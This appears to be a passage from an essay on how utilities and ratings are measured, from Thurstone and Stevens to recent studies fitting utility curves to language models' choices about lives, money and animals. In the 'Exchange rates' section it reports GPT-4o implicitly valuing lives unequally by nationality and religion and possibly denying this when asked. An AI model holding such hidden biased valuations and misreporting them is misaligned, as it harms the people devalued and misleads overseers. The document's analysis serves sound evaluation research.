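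Researchers often get finite utilities by adding a regularizer, which penalizes extreme values. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (Varin and Firth, 2024) discusses the ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared utilities. In the paper's simulations, a new way of choosing the penalty's strength gave much better predictions than ordinary maximum likelihood. The penalty is useful for predicting winners, but when one option always wins, it also determines the distance between that option's utility and the others.

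With all spreads set to 1, each question asked ten times and a penalty of half the sum of the squared utilities, the fit places neighbouring outcomes 1.7 apart. Making the penalty one-tenth as strong widens the gap to 3.0. So does keeping the original penalty and asking each question 100 times, even though the evaluator only repeats the same answers.

The calculation doesn't use the number of people. If the researcher had asked about 10, 20 and 30 people instead of 10, 100 and 1,000, the larger number would still have been chosen every time, and the fitted utilities would have been identical. The researcher's choice of numbers therefore determines whether the same utilities, plotted against the number of people, lie on a straight line (for 10, 20 and 30) or a logarithmic curve (for 10, 100 and 1,000).

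In these cases, how consistently someone chooses one option over another is also a poor guide to how much more they value it. Someone who cares about every life will always choose to save 1,001 people over 1,000, although the difference is only one life.

With some language models, researchers can read the probability of each answer instead of counting sampled answers. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) did this for 500 items, using 12,500 comparisons and setting every spread to 1. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 then produce different utility gaps, although ten sampled answers would usually be unanimous in both cases.

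But the result now depends heavily on the assumed shape of the noise. A choice probability of 0.999 implies a utility gap about 4.4 times the gap for 0.76 under the Thurstonian model, but six times under the Bradley–Terry model. The probabilities may also be unstable, as they sometimes were when Buchanan and Foster added a plainly worse asset to a choice.

### When noise grows with the number of people

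A fit can also go wrong when the evaluator does waver. Suppose an evaluator values relief in exact proportion to the number of people, n, but the spread also grows in proportion, to c × n. A valuation of 100 people might typically be off by 30, and a valuation of 1,000 people by 300. The probability of choosing 2n people over n is then

Φ((2n − n) / √((2cn)² + (cn)²)) = Φ(1 / (c√5))

The number of people cancels out, so if c is 0.3, the probability is 0.93 whether the choice is between 10 people and 20 or between a million and two million. A researcher who assumes equal spreads will therefore infer the same gap each time. The table shows the fitted utilities when the researcher compares neighbouring rows, sets every spread to 1 and starts from 0.

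| People relieved | Actual value | Actual spread | Chance of beating the row above | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 30 | – | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 60 | 0.93 | 2.1 |
| 400 | 400 | 120 | 0.93 | 4.2 |
| 800 | 800 | 240 | 0.93 | 6.3 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 480 | 0.93 | 8.4 |

The actual value doubles from one row to the next, but the fitted utility rises by only 2.1. The fit has turned a linear valuation into a logarithmic curve. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the evaluator cares less and less about each additional person.

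Thurstone knew of this problem. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens, A, B and C, in increasing order of excellence. The spread of judgements about each is one and a half times the spread for the one before. People judge B better than A 71 per cent of the time, and C better than B equally often, yet C exceeds B by one and a half times as much as B exceeds A.

In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone uses the same reasoning to separate Weber's law from Fechner's. Weber's law is that the smallest difference people notice is a fixed percentage of the starting amount. Fechner's law is that sensation grows logarithmically. Thurstone argues that the same data can support both laws if all the spreads are equal, but otherwise one may hold without the other. So an evaluator who distinguishes 100 people from 200 as reliably as 1,000 from 2,000 does not necessarily value people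 logarithmically.

The calculation also assumes that the errors for the two options are independent, which is doubtful when both involve the same kind of harm. On a day when an evaluator thinks pain is especially bad, relief for n people and relief for 2n people will both seem more valuable than usual. In the example, a correlation of 0.9 between the errors would raise the probability of choosing 2n from 0.93 to 0.998, and a perfect correlation would raise it to 0.9996. Ten answers would then almost always be unanimous, and the penalty would again largely determine the gaps.

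### Fitting the spreads and mixing the outcomes

Defenders of fitted utilities reply that nobody has to assume equal spreads. Thurstone called the version with equal spreads Case V and the one with different spreads Case III. His *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* gives a method for estimating the spreads and a criterion for deciding which version to use for a set of data. Mazeika and colleagues also estimate a separate spread for each outcome. If the estimated spreads correctly increase with the number of people, the fit can recover the straight line.

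Estimating the spreads takes more data. Three outcomes give only three pairs, but there are four unknowns even after the researcher fixes the zero and the unit. Five outcomes give ten pairs and eight unknowns, which leaves a little information to check the result.

This remedy also requires precise data. A linear evaluator with growing noise and a logarithmic evaluator with constant noise can both choose 200 people over 100 with a probability of 0.93. To distinguish them, the researcher must compare outcomes that differ more. In a choice between 400 people and 100, the linear evaluator picks the smaller number about eight times in 1,000, and the logarithmic evaluator does so once or twice in 1,000. Ten questions per pair would almost never reveal this difference. The remedy also still relies on the assumptions that the noise is normal and independent.

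Another reply is that a good study also compares numbers of people with other kinds of outcome. Suppose an evaluator always prefers relief for 2,000 people to relief for 1,000, so that comparing the two directly doesn't show how far apart they are. Suppose the set also includes a new bridge, a cleaner river and a school. If these rank between the two, and the evaluator chooses each outcome over the next one down about 76 per cent of the time, the four steps of one unit each put relief for 2,000 people four units above relief for 1,000. This resembles Edgeworth's proposal to measure pleasure by counting just-perceivable increments.

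This reply assumes that all the outcomes lie on one scale. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges this assumption. It found that several underlying orderings predicted the choices of open-weight language models better than one did, on material ranging from jokes to moral dilemmas. If an evaluator ranks bridges by one standard and people in pain by another, comparisons with the bridge don't measure how much worse it is for more people to be in pain.

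Using mixed comparisons also requires assuming that an outcome's spread, σ, stays the same whatever the researcher compares it with. But choosing between 1,000 and 2,000 people in pain is easy because the evaluator only has to compare two numbers, while choosing between 1,000 people in pain and a collapsed bridge requires weighing two very different losses. The noise then depends on the pair, so no single σ for the 1,000 people will suit both questions.

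### Bundles and lotteries

A fixed zero and unit require comparisons that build in an assumption about how values combine. One option is to offer bundles, in which two outcomes happen together. If the value of a bundle is the sum of its parts, with everything measured from zero, then

U(A and B) − U₀ = (U(A) − U₀) + (U(B) − U₀)

Here U₀ is the utility of nothing happening. If A has a fitted utility of 5, B has 6 and the bundle of both has 8, the zero must be at 3. Measured from there, A is worth 2, B 3 and the bundle 5. Other bundles should give the same zero. If they don't, the values don't add up or the fit has the wrong spacing. Thurstone reports in *The Measurement of Value* that his laboratory had found a zero for a utility scale in a similar way, and had shown experimentally that subjective values are additive.

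Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, explains that such addition requires a natural way of joining the things that have well-being, just as lengths can be added by laying rods end to end. He considers joining periods within a life, lives that people lead side by side or in sequence, and propositions about how well someone's life goes. Joining two outcomes in a bundle means that both happen, and adding their values assumes that neither outcome changes the value of the other. A bridge and a road to it would violate this assumption, because each makes the other more valuable.

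Using bundles of outcomes to measure value can also be circular. Relief for 1,000 people in one town together with relief for 1,000 in another is relief for 2,000 people, so a researcher who assumes that those values add up has assumed linear scaling. It is better to set the scale with unrelated outcomes. Suppose outcomes A and B are equally good and don't affect each other, and let A be the unit. If the evaluator finds relief for 1,000 people as good as A, and relief for 10,000 as good as A and B together, then relief for 10,000 is worth only twice as much as relief for 1,000.

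This method's reliance on ties is an advantage. When two outcomes have the same average utility, the formula gives a probability of 0.5 whatever their spreads, so noise that grows with the number of people doesn't change where ties occur.

Lotteries work in a similar way, with probabilities instead of bundles. The evaluator chooses between certain relief for 1,000 people and a gamble that brings relief to either 10,000 people or no one. If relief for no one counts as 0 and relief for 1,000 people counts as 1, the value of relief for 10,000 is 1 divided by the chance of success at which the evaluator is indifferent between the two options. Indifference at 10 per cent gives a value of 10, as the additive rule requires, while indifference at 50 per cent gives a value of only 2.

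This calculation assumes that the evaluator accepts the stated probabilities and maximises expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by comparing each lottery's fitted utility with its expected utility, and found closer agreement in more capable models.

Risk aversion complicates results from lotteries. An evaluator might value every life equally but dislike the risk of saving nobody, and therefore demand a 20 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people before giving up a certain 1,000. The calculated utility of saving 10,000 would then be only five times that of saving 1,000. Buchanan and Foster found some risk aversion in all twelve language models they tested on investment choices, so lotteries could make a model's valuation look more concave than it is. If choices between bundles, which involve no risk, also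 give a ratio of five, risk aversion is unlikely to be the explanation.

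## Does the flatness go away when the response format changes?

If the scale's ceiling keeps ratings flat, they should climb more steeply once respondents can give any number. If the evaluator never took in the number of people or days, a new format should change little. Payments for saving birds favour the second explanation, since they barely rose with the number of birds even though dollars have no upper limit. But that survey had no bounded scale for comparison, so studies that put the same items to evaluators in several formats are a better test.

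### Magnitude estimation and category rating

In magnitude estimation, respondents can give any positive number, in proportion to how strong something seems. Stevens developed the method in the 1950s to measure sensations such as loudness. The experimenter might play a reference tone, called the modulus, and call its loudness 10. A tone that seems twice as loud gets a 20, and one that seems a hundred times as loud gets 1,000. Some experimenters leave out the modulus and let each respondent choose a starting number.

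Stevens found that the estimates usually follow a power law:

estimate = k × (size of the stimulus)^ρ

The constant k depends only on the starting number. The exponent ρ describes the shape of the curve. Doubling the stimulus doubles the estimate if ρ is 1, as linear scaling requires, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if ρ is 0.5. The exponent is close to 1 for line length and about a third for brightness.

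In category rating, the bounded alternative, respondents sort the stimuli into a fixed number of categories, such as 1 to 7. In *Ratio Scales and Category Scales for a Dozen Perceptual Continua* (1957), Stevens and Eugene Galanter compared this format with magnitude estimation. For loudness, heaviness, duration and other attributes that vary in amount, the category ratings rose quickly at first and then flattened when plotted against the magnitude estimates. For attributes such as pitch, which vary more in kind than in amount, the two formats agreed much better.

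Stevens thought this curve arises because equal differences are easier to notice between small stimuli than between large ones (Weber's law), so people use more of their categories at the lower end. A ceiling doesn't explain the curve, because a respondent who knows the weakest and strongest stimuli can divide the categories evenly between them.

The disagreement between the formats doesn't show which is right. Stevens trusted the magnitude estimates. Warren Torgerson argued in 1961 that people perceive only one relation between two stimuli, and report it as a ratio or as a difference depending on the instructions. If so, both formats start from the same latent values, and choosing between their curves requires an assumption about the response function.

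Open scales also have range effects. Robert Teghtsoonian found in the 1970s that the exponents from magnitude estimation tend to fall as the range of stimuli widens. Even with no upper limit, respondents may compress a very wide range into the numbers they are comfortable using.

### How raters spread their answers over the categories

Allen Parducci offered a different account of category ratings in 1965, called range-frequency theory. He proposed that raters compromise between two habits. One is to divide the distance between the smallest and largest items into equal steps. The other is to use every category about equally often, which spaces the items by rank. The position of an item on the scale, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, is then

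J = w × (s − s_min)/(s_max − s_min) + (1 − w) × (rank − 1)/(N − 1)

Here s is the size of the item, s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest sizes in the set, N is the number of items, and w is the weight on the first habit. The table shows the theory's predictions for five outcomes on a 1-to-10 scale when both habits have equal weight.

| People affected | Equal steps only | Rank only | Both equally |
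|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| 800 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 1,600 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The ratings in the last column flatten as the number of people grows, although this rater may value everyone equally. This happens because the researcher chose numbers that double each time, so most of them fall at the low end of the range. With evenly spaced numbers, such as 100, 475, 850, 1,225 and 1,600, the two habits agree and the ratings form a straight line. The rating of the 400-person outcome would also rise from 4.2 to 10 if the researcher dropped the two larger outcomes.

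A curve of category ratings depends partly on which items the researcher included. A rater who sees only one outcome has no others to compare it with and must remember or imagine a range.

Adding more categories is a much smaller change than removing the top. *Rating Scale Research relevant to score voting* (Smith, 2013) reviews decades of studies on the best number of categories, though Smith campaigns for a voting system that uses ratings. In one of the studies, 149 people rated shops and restaurants on scales of 2 to 11 points and on a scale from 0 to 100. They felt the longest scale let them express themselves best, but their ratings two weeks later matched the originals less well on that scale than on the eight-point one. These studies concern reliability, and a rater could be perfectly reliable on a 101-point scale and still compress large numbers.

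### Happiness reports with and without a top

Tanaka, Yamada and colleagues (2016), in *Overstatement in happiness reporting with ordinal, bounded scale*, asked the same people to report their happiness in both formats. Thirty volunteers lay in a brain scanner and saw amounts of money between 0 and 10,000 yen, one of which they might win. After each amount, they had 2.5 seconds to say aloud how happy they were. In some trials they answered with a number from 1 to 9, and in others with any whole number from 0 upwards. As a control, they judged how much of a black-and-white mosaic was white, in both formats.

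People chose very different numbers on the open scale, so the researchers discarded outliers and rescaled each person's answers to run from 1 to 9. Reported happiness on the open scale then rose in a straight line with the amount of money, but on the bounded scale it flattened at higher amounts.

The bounded answers were also higher than the open ones over much of the range, which Tanaka and colleagues interpret as overstatement. But the rescaling gives both sets the same endpoints, and a flattening curve always lies above a straight line between the same two points. The overstatement may therefore be the same finding as the flattening.

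The bounded answers flattened even though the scale had enough room for them to rise evenly. Each step from 1 to 9 could have stood for 1,250 yen, and the volunteers had seen examples of the stimuli before the scan. As in Stevens and Galanter's experiments, having to choose a category seems to have flattened the ratings.

Judgments of white area in the mosaics flattened in both formats, which complicates this conclusion. The money results may have differed because those trials displayed a number and the mosaics did not. Someone who sees 5,000 yen can answer "5,000" or "50" without considering how the amount feels, and such answers fall exactly on a straight line. The open format may have made it easier to copy the number instead of revealing a linear latent value.

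The statistical tests also treat more than 2,300 answers as independent, although they came from only 30 people. The difference between the formats is therefore less certain than the published significance levels suggest.

### Outrage and punitive damages

An open scale can create a new problem because respondents disagree about how large their numbers should be. American juries sometimes award punitive damages, which the defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) asked people eligible for jury service to read personal injury cases and judge how outrageous the defendant's actions were, how severe the punishment should be, and how many dollars the defendant should pay.

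Respondents largely agreed about outrage and the severity of punishment when they rated them on a scale from 0 to 6. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade report in *Assessing Punitive Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law* that these ratings were much the same across race, age, education, wealth and gender. The dollar awards were far more erratic, and they still varied widely when the researchers combined individual answers into simulated juries of twelve.

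The dollar scale has no modulus (a reference case with a set value), so every respondent must decide how many dollars a moderately bad case deserves. Suppose two jurors think that case B deserves five times the punishment of case A, and case C five times the punishment of B. One awards $20,000, $100,000 and $500,000, and the other awards $1 million, $5 million and $25 million. They agree on every ratio, but the second juror's awards are fifty times as large. Their average award for A is $510,000, which is more than the first juror would award for C.

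A researcher can remove this difference by dividing each person's answers by that person's answer to a common reference case. The researcher can also prevent it by telling everyone to assume a fixed value for the reference case (a modulus), such as $100,000 for case A. Both methods need each respondent to judge at least one case besides the reference. If each person judges only one case and there is no modulus, differences between people mix with differences between cases, and only a large sample can separate them.

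Kahneman and colleagues found that the severity of the plaintiff's injury did strongly affect awards on the open scale, as did the size of the defendant's firm. Agreement on the bounded scale also needs careful interpretation, because two answers between 0 and 6 can differ by at most six points, while two awards can differ by a factor of a thousand. Two respondents who both rate one case 6 and another 3 may still disagree about how much worse the first case is.

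### Language models rating gains and losses

Marks and Vollberg's experiment on small gains and losses is the most detailed comparison of formats for language models. The scale always ran from −50 to +50, but the researchers varied how much a model could see when it rated an outcome. In the main task, they told the model that it would pick one of two shapes at random and would win or lose a stated amount if it picked correctly. The model then rated how that win or loss would feel. They used 20 amounts from £0.20 to £12, each as a gain and as a loss, and repeated the task in 30 independent runs for each model.

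They tested nine chat models in single evaluation, with each outcome in a separate prompt. They also reported older results for a tenth model, a version of Meta's Llama without the further training that turns a model into an assistant. They tested two of the chat models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, in two more conditions. In the memory condition, the prompt for each outcome included the earlier questions and the model's answers. In joint evaluation, the model saw all 40 outcomes in one numbered list and rated them together.

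Marks and Vollberg fitted a power law to the ratings, with separate exponents for gains and losses. In single evaluation, the exponents of the nine chat models ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. With an exponent of 0.37, a payment sixty times as large gets a rating 4.5 times as strong, and with 0.01 the rating is only 4 per cent stronger. The standard estimate for people, based on their choices between gambles, is about 0.88. The older Llama model had an exponent of about 0.07, so the later training is unlikely to be the only cause of the flatness.

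The next table gives the exponents for the two models in all three conditions. The last two columns show the ratings for the smallest and largest gains, calculated from the fitted curves.

| Model | Condition | Exponent for gains | Exponent for losses | Winning £0.20 | Winning £12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Single | 0.20 | 0.17 | 13 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Memory | 0.56 | 0.53 | 4 | 44 |
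| Kimi K2.5 | Joint | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1 | 50 |
| GPT-5-nano | Single | 0.16 | 0.17 | 21 | 40 |
| GPT-5-nano | Memory | 0.34 | 0.45 | 12 | 48 |
| GPT-5-nano | Joint | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.3 | 18 |

The ratings became steadily more linear as the models could compare more outcomes. A second study replaced the game with a stock-trading app and the pounds with percentage changes in a share price. The exponents for the same two models were between 0.26 and 0.43 in single evaluation, between 0.52 and 0.68 with memory, and 0.98 or 0.99 in joint evaluation.

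### Missing comparisons and the ceiling

The ratings became more linear even though the scale still ended at 50. The models had also left part of the scale unused in single evaluation. Kimi's fitted rating for winning £12 was only 30. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely distinguished between the amounts. Its fitted ratings were 24 for £0.20 and 27 for £12, both near the middle of the positive half of the scale, so a wider scale would probably not have helped it.

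The lack of a comparison is a better explanation. A model that sees no other amounts may respond mainly to whether it won or lost. Marks and Vollberg compare this to findings that people make better use of an attribute when they can see several options side by side. Boyle makes the same point about the bird survey.

Joint evaluation changed the answer format as well as the context, since the model had to produce a list of whole numbers. A list might encourage a model to spread out its ratings without really comparing the outcomes. But the exponents also rose, although by less, in the memory condition, where the model still rated one outcome at a time.

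In the memory condition, the ceiling did flatten the ratings in some runs. A curve that rises almost straight and then levels off fit best in 16 of the 60 runs in the game and 22 of the 60 in the trading study. A model that first rates a £4 win at 40 has little room left when a £12 win appears, so it has to compress the larger amounts to stay consistent with its earlier rating.

Marks and Vollberg didn't try a wider or unbounded scale. They argue that the bound is unlikely to fully explain the flatness because most models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, and a scale with equal room on both sides should affect both in the same way. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. This shows that something besides the bound affected the ratings. But Gemini's exponent was also lower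 for gains (0.15) than for losses (0.35), as one would expect if the ceiling had limited its ratings of the largest gains.

The models' choices give another reason to doubt that they ignored the amounts. In a separate task, each model chose between a gamble and a sure outcome. When each choice had its own prompt, GPT-5-nano took the gamble 99.9 per cent of the time if the gamble had the higher average payoff and 0.2 per cent if it had the lower. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose between a guaranteed £0 and gambles that mixed gains with losses, its choices implied an exponent of 0.97 for gains, compared with 0.03 in its ratings. However, a choice always shows at least two outcomes, so these results also fit the idea that models need something to compare.

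### Copying the displayed numbers

The straight lines in joint evaluation may reflect arithmetic on the displayed amounts more than any judgment of their value. In 25 of its 30 joint runs, GPT-5-nano repeated each amount as a rounded number, giving +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. It did the same in 13 of 30 runs in the trading study. The other runs followed a steeper straight line.

An automatic check flagged 275 of the 1,200 joint ratings in the game as copies of the amount. It missed the copied losses because it removed the minus sign from each amount before comparing it with the rating. Marks and Vollberg treat the copied numbers as legitimate ratings and report that removing the flagged ones doesn't change the result. This is unsurprising, since the copied losses remain in the data and also lie on a straight line.

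A rating of 12 for £12 is a reasonable answer from an evaluator that values money linearly. But a model could also give that rating by copying the number without valuing the money, just as Tanaka's volunteers could have repeated the number of yen. GPT-5-nano's ratings also left most of the scale unused, so they don't fit Parducci's idea that raters spread their answers over the available range.

Kimi did use the whole range, giving about 50 points to £12 and 9 to £2. Multiplying every amount by 50/12 produces almost exactly these ratings. Marks and Vollberg say that Parducci's range-frequency theory predicts the straightening, but it does so only if the rater divides the range into equal steps and ignores rank. Half of the amounts in the study were £2 or less, so if Kimi had given range and rank equal weight, it would have rated a £2 win about 16. Kimi's ratings therefore fit simple multiplication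 better than they fit the way people usually rate.

The narrow range of amounts also limits what the experiment can show about extent. The largest amount was only sixty times the smallest, so a linear scale needed one point for every 24 pence. If the range ran from one person in pain to a million, the scale's coarseness would again be a serious obstacle, regardless of what the model is shown.

### Language models as judges

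Researchers also use language models as judges to score written answers. This research has little to do with number or duration, but it shows how models use rating scales. Girrbach and colleagues found that their judges rated most answers near the top of the scale, and suggest that most answers look good to a model that sees them one at a time. This fits the results for money. They also note that showing a model both answers together can reduce the problem.

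A finer scale breaks some ties between answers, but not always correctly. The table shows how often two of the judges ranked a pair of answers in the same order as GPT-4.

| Judge | Scale | Same order as GPT-4 | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 17% | 69% | 14% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34% | 34% | 32% |

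Most of the Llama model's new distinctions agreed with GPT-4, but about half of InternLM's disagreed, so for InternLM the extra points added nearly as much noise as information.

Much wider scales don't necessarily spread the ratings out either. GPT-5-mini placed most answers to a set of difficult prompts near the top of both a 0–5 scale and a 0–1,000 scale. When Kim and colleagues converted the scores to a common 0–100 scale, the averages were 97.4 and 93.9, respectively. GPT-5-mini also wrote the answers, so some of the high scores may be deserved.

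The numbers at the ends of the range had a larger effect than its width. About 16 per cent of the converted scores from a 6.0–7.0 range differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 range, compared with 82 per cent from an equally wide 6.2–7.2 range. A response function that depends on whether the maximum is a round number can't be a simple linear conversion from a latent value.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* helps separate the range of a scale from the number of available answers. Its twelve human raters and six models could use fractions on every scale, so a 0–5 scale allowed distinctions as fine as those on a 0–100 scale. The models' scores were still inconsistent across scales for open-ended conversations and summaries, but were much more consistent for tasks with clearer criteria, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

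Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) report more favourable results in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* They had ten recent models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, using three kinds of prompt and four scales, and compared the results with average human ratings on a 1–7 scale. The models' average ratings typically differed from the human averages by only 0.11 points. Changing the scale alone shifted a model's average by up to 0.93 points, but most shifts were much smaller. Errors were slightly smaller on the finer scales (0–1 and 0–100) than on the 1–7 and −3 to 3 scales.

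These results support using bounded scales for qualities that people judge within a narrow range, such as the toxicity of a single sentence. They don't show that the same models could rate the total harm from a million toxic sentences, because the human ratings used as the standard also stopped at 7.

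## What fitted utilities of language models show about number and time

Utilities fitted to language models' choices have no maximum, but they still flatten as the number of lives grows. The models may value each additional life less than the one before, or the fitting method may create the curve, as it did in the earlier example of a linear evaluator whose noise grew with the number of people.

### The logarithmic curves in *Utility Engineering*

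Mazeika and colleagues wanted to know how language models trade different goods against each other. They wrote outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X could be lives in a particular country, animals of one species or the wellbeing of a particular person. Each prompt described two states of the world and asked which one the model would prefer, and the model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers fitted a utility to every outcome and then drew a curve through the utilities for each good:

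U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X

Here b_X is the utility of one unit, because ln(1) is 0, and a_X is how steeply utility rises with ln(N). Multiplying N by ten adds a_X × ln(10), or about 2.3a_X, whatever N was before.

| Step | Additional lives | Utility added | Average per additional life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 lives | 9 | 2.3a | 0.26a |
| 10 to 100 lives | 90 | 2.3a | 0.026a |
| 100 to 1,000 lives | 900 | 2.3a | 0.0026a |

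Going from 100 to 1,000 lives saved adds no more utility than going from 10 to 100. Under the additive rule, it would add ten times as much, because it saves ten times as many additional people.

Taken literally, this is an extreme valuation. An evaluator that maximised expected utility on this curve would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and a coin toss that saves either 10 or 1,000, although the coin toss saves 505 on average. The curve also falls without limit as N approaches zero, so the utility of saving nobody is undefined. At best, the curve describes a valuation over the range of numbers the researchers used.

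### Exchange rates

To find an exchange rate, Mazeika and colleagues look for the amounts of two goods that have the same utility. If N_X units of one good are as good as N_Y units of another, then

a_X × ln(N_X) + b_X = a_Y × ln(N_Y) + b_Y

The ratio of N_Y to N_X is the same at every quantity only when the two curves are equally steep. Suppose one good has a = 1 and b = 1, and another has a = 0.8 and b = 0. One unit of the first is then worth about 3.5 units of the second, but 100 units are worth about 1,100, or 11 each. Starting from one unit of the second good instead gives a rate of 2.7 units of the second per unit of the first, rather than 3.5. Mazeika and colleagues combine the two directions into a single rate.

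They calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They add that asking the model directly about such a preference may produce a denial.

These exchange rates don't show that GPT-4o's valuations are concave. Stretching or compressing the whole utility scale keeps equal utilities equal, so a model that valued lives linearly could have the same rates. The shape of the utility curve matters only when the researcher has to estimate a point of equal utility between or beyond the quantities in the data.

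Small errors in utility can still greatly change the exchange rates. If a is 0.7, a tenfold exchange rate corresponds to a gap of only 1.6 units of utility, and an error of half a unit would double or halve the rate.

### How well the curve fits

Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithmic curve often fits very well. They illustrate this with GPT-4o's utilities for different amounts of wellbeing, and they leave out any good for which the curve's mean squared error exceeds 0.05. At that limit, the curve is typically off by about 0.22 on a scale where most utilities lie between −3 and 3.

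This limit is strict enough to exclude a straight line over a wide range. Suppose fitted utilities rise by 5 units between 1 and 1,000 lives, with data at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. If the utilities were proportional to the number of lives, the best logarithmic curve would have a mean squared error of about 1.4. The fitted utilities therefore do flatten as the number of lives grows, whatever the cause.

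But meeting the limit doesn't establish that the curve is logarithmic. If the utilities in this example followed a power law with an exponent of 0.1, a logarithmic curve would still fit them with an error of 0.036, which is within the limit. The two curves look alike up to 1,000 lives but diverge at higher numbers. At a million lives, the logarithmic curve is 10 units above the utility of one life, and the power law is 15 units above.

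A better test would fit linear, power and logarithmic curves to the utilities of some of the numbers and see which curve best predicts the utilities of the rest. Mazeika and colleagues report only the logarithmic fit.

### Order and proportion

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the method with seven more recent models. Three of their four sets of outcomes varied how many people of one religion, people of one country or animals of one species would be saved. Within each religion, country or species, the rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility averaged 0.9998. The lowest average for any model on any one set was 0.9979.

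These models therefore almost always ranked saving more above saving fewer of the same kind. This is strong evidence that they do not ignore number completely, at least when the two outcomes are presented side by side. The people who offered about $80 to save either 2,000 or 200,000 birds each saw only one of those numbers.

But a rank correlation uses only the order of the utilities, so it equals 1 whether the thousandth life adds as much as the first or almost nothing. In Zhou and Ackerman's results for DeepSeek V3.2, saving one Christian has a utility of −2.57 and saving 1,000 has a utility of +2.49. The next table shows three curves that pass through both values. The values for 10 and 100 are calculations, not results from the study.

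| Christians saved | Linear | Square root | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| 10 | −2.52 | −2.21 | −0.88 |
| 100 | −2.07 | −1.08 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.49 |

All three curves have a rank correlation of exactly 1 with the number saved, so that correlation can't distinguish between them. The ratio of the two published values can't either, because Zhou and Ackerman shifted each set of utilities to average zero. The utility of −2.57 for saving one Christian means only that this outcome is well below the average for the set, not that the model treats it as bad.

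For example, Qwen3.6 Plus, a model from Alibaba, has fitted utilities of −2.49 for saving one cockroach, −2.13 for two and −1.94 for 60. The step from 2 to 60 is only about half as large as the step from 1 to 2. On a logarithmic curve it would be almost five times as large, so the utilities flatten even faster than a logarithm.

A logarithmic curve through these three points would still have a mean squared error of 0.014, well below Mazeika and colleagues' limit of 0.05. The utilities vary so little that even a flat line would have an error of 0.052, just over the limit. An absolute limit on error is therefore a weak test for goods whose utilities barely change.

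The order of the outcomes is more informative here than the distances between their utilities. These were the three lowest utilities in the model's set of animals, and it ranked saving 60 cockroaches below saving a single jellyfish or tarantula. A linear evaluator could agree if it valued saving one cockroach less than a sixtieth as much as saving one jellyfish. Otherwise, the model gave too little weight to the number of cockroaches.

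### Whether the method produces the curve

Zhou and Ackerman's procedure gave little information about the size of the gaps between utilities, because they set the temperature to zero and asked about each pair once in each order. A model could choose an outcome in both orders, in one or in neither, so the outcome's share of the choices could only be 1, 0.5 or 0.

When an evaluator always chooses the outcome with more lives, the fitted distances between outcomes depend on which other outcomes are in the set. Suppose a researcher asks about 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives in each of 40 countries, and the evaluator values all lives almost equally. It will rank the 40 outcomes with 1,000 lives first, then the 40 with 100, and so on. A fit to these choices will space the four groups roughly equally. Each tenfold increase will then seem to add the same utility, even though the value the evaluator assigns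 is linear in the number of lives.

Zhou and Ackerman's results for religions look somewhat like this. For every model, the three outcomes with the highest utilities each save 1,000 people, and the three with the lowest each save one.

The best argument that the fitted distances mean something comes from Mazeika and colleagues' lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In capable models, the lotteries' fitted utilities came close to their expected utilities. An arbitrary spacing would be unlikely to produce this agreement, because compressing the upper part of a utility scale changes which outcome lies halfway between two others. If the agreement also holds for numbers of lives, the evaluator in the last example would fail the test. It would rank an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000 people well above saving 100, while its fitted utilities for the two would be equal.

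But the published result averages each model's error across many lotteries, so it doesn't show whether the agreement holds for numbers of lives in particular. A concave valuation of money would also be much less surprising than a concave valuation of lives, since a person's second million dollars usually benefits them less than the first.

Zhou and Ackerman also tested their fits on held-out choices and predicted 94 per cent of them correctly on average. But they held out pairs of outcomes rather than numbers, so a fit can estimate the utility of saving 60 people from other pairs and use it to predict the choice in a held-out pair, without a curve relating utility to number. Like *Utility Engineering*, their study doesn't compare linear, power and logarithmic curves on numbers left out of the fit.

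### Exchange rates in different contexts

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or placed them after long software engineering logs. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, and compared the results with a neutral version with no writing task. Each model reasoned briefly before choosing.

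The overall order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But about 61 per cent of outcomes differed significantly in rank between at least one pair of contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. In the neutral, news and Reddit versions, it did so for none of the regions.

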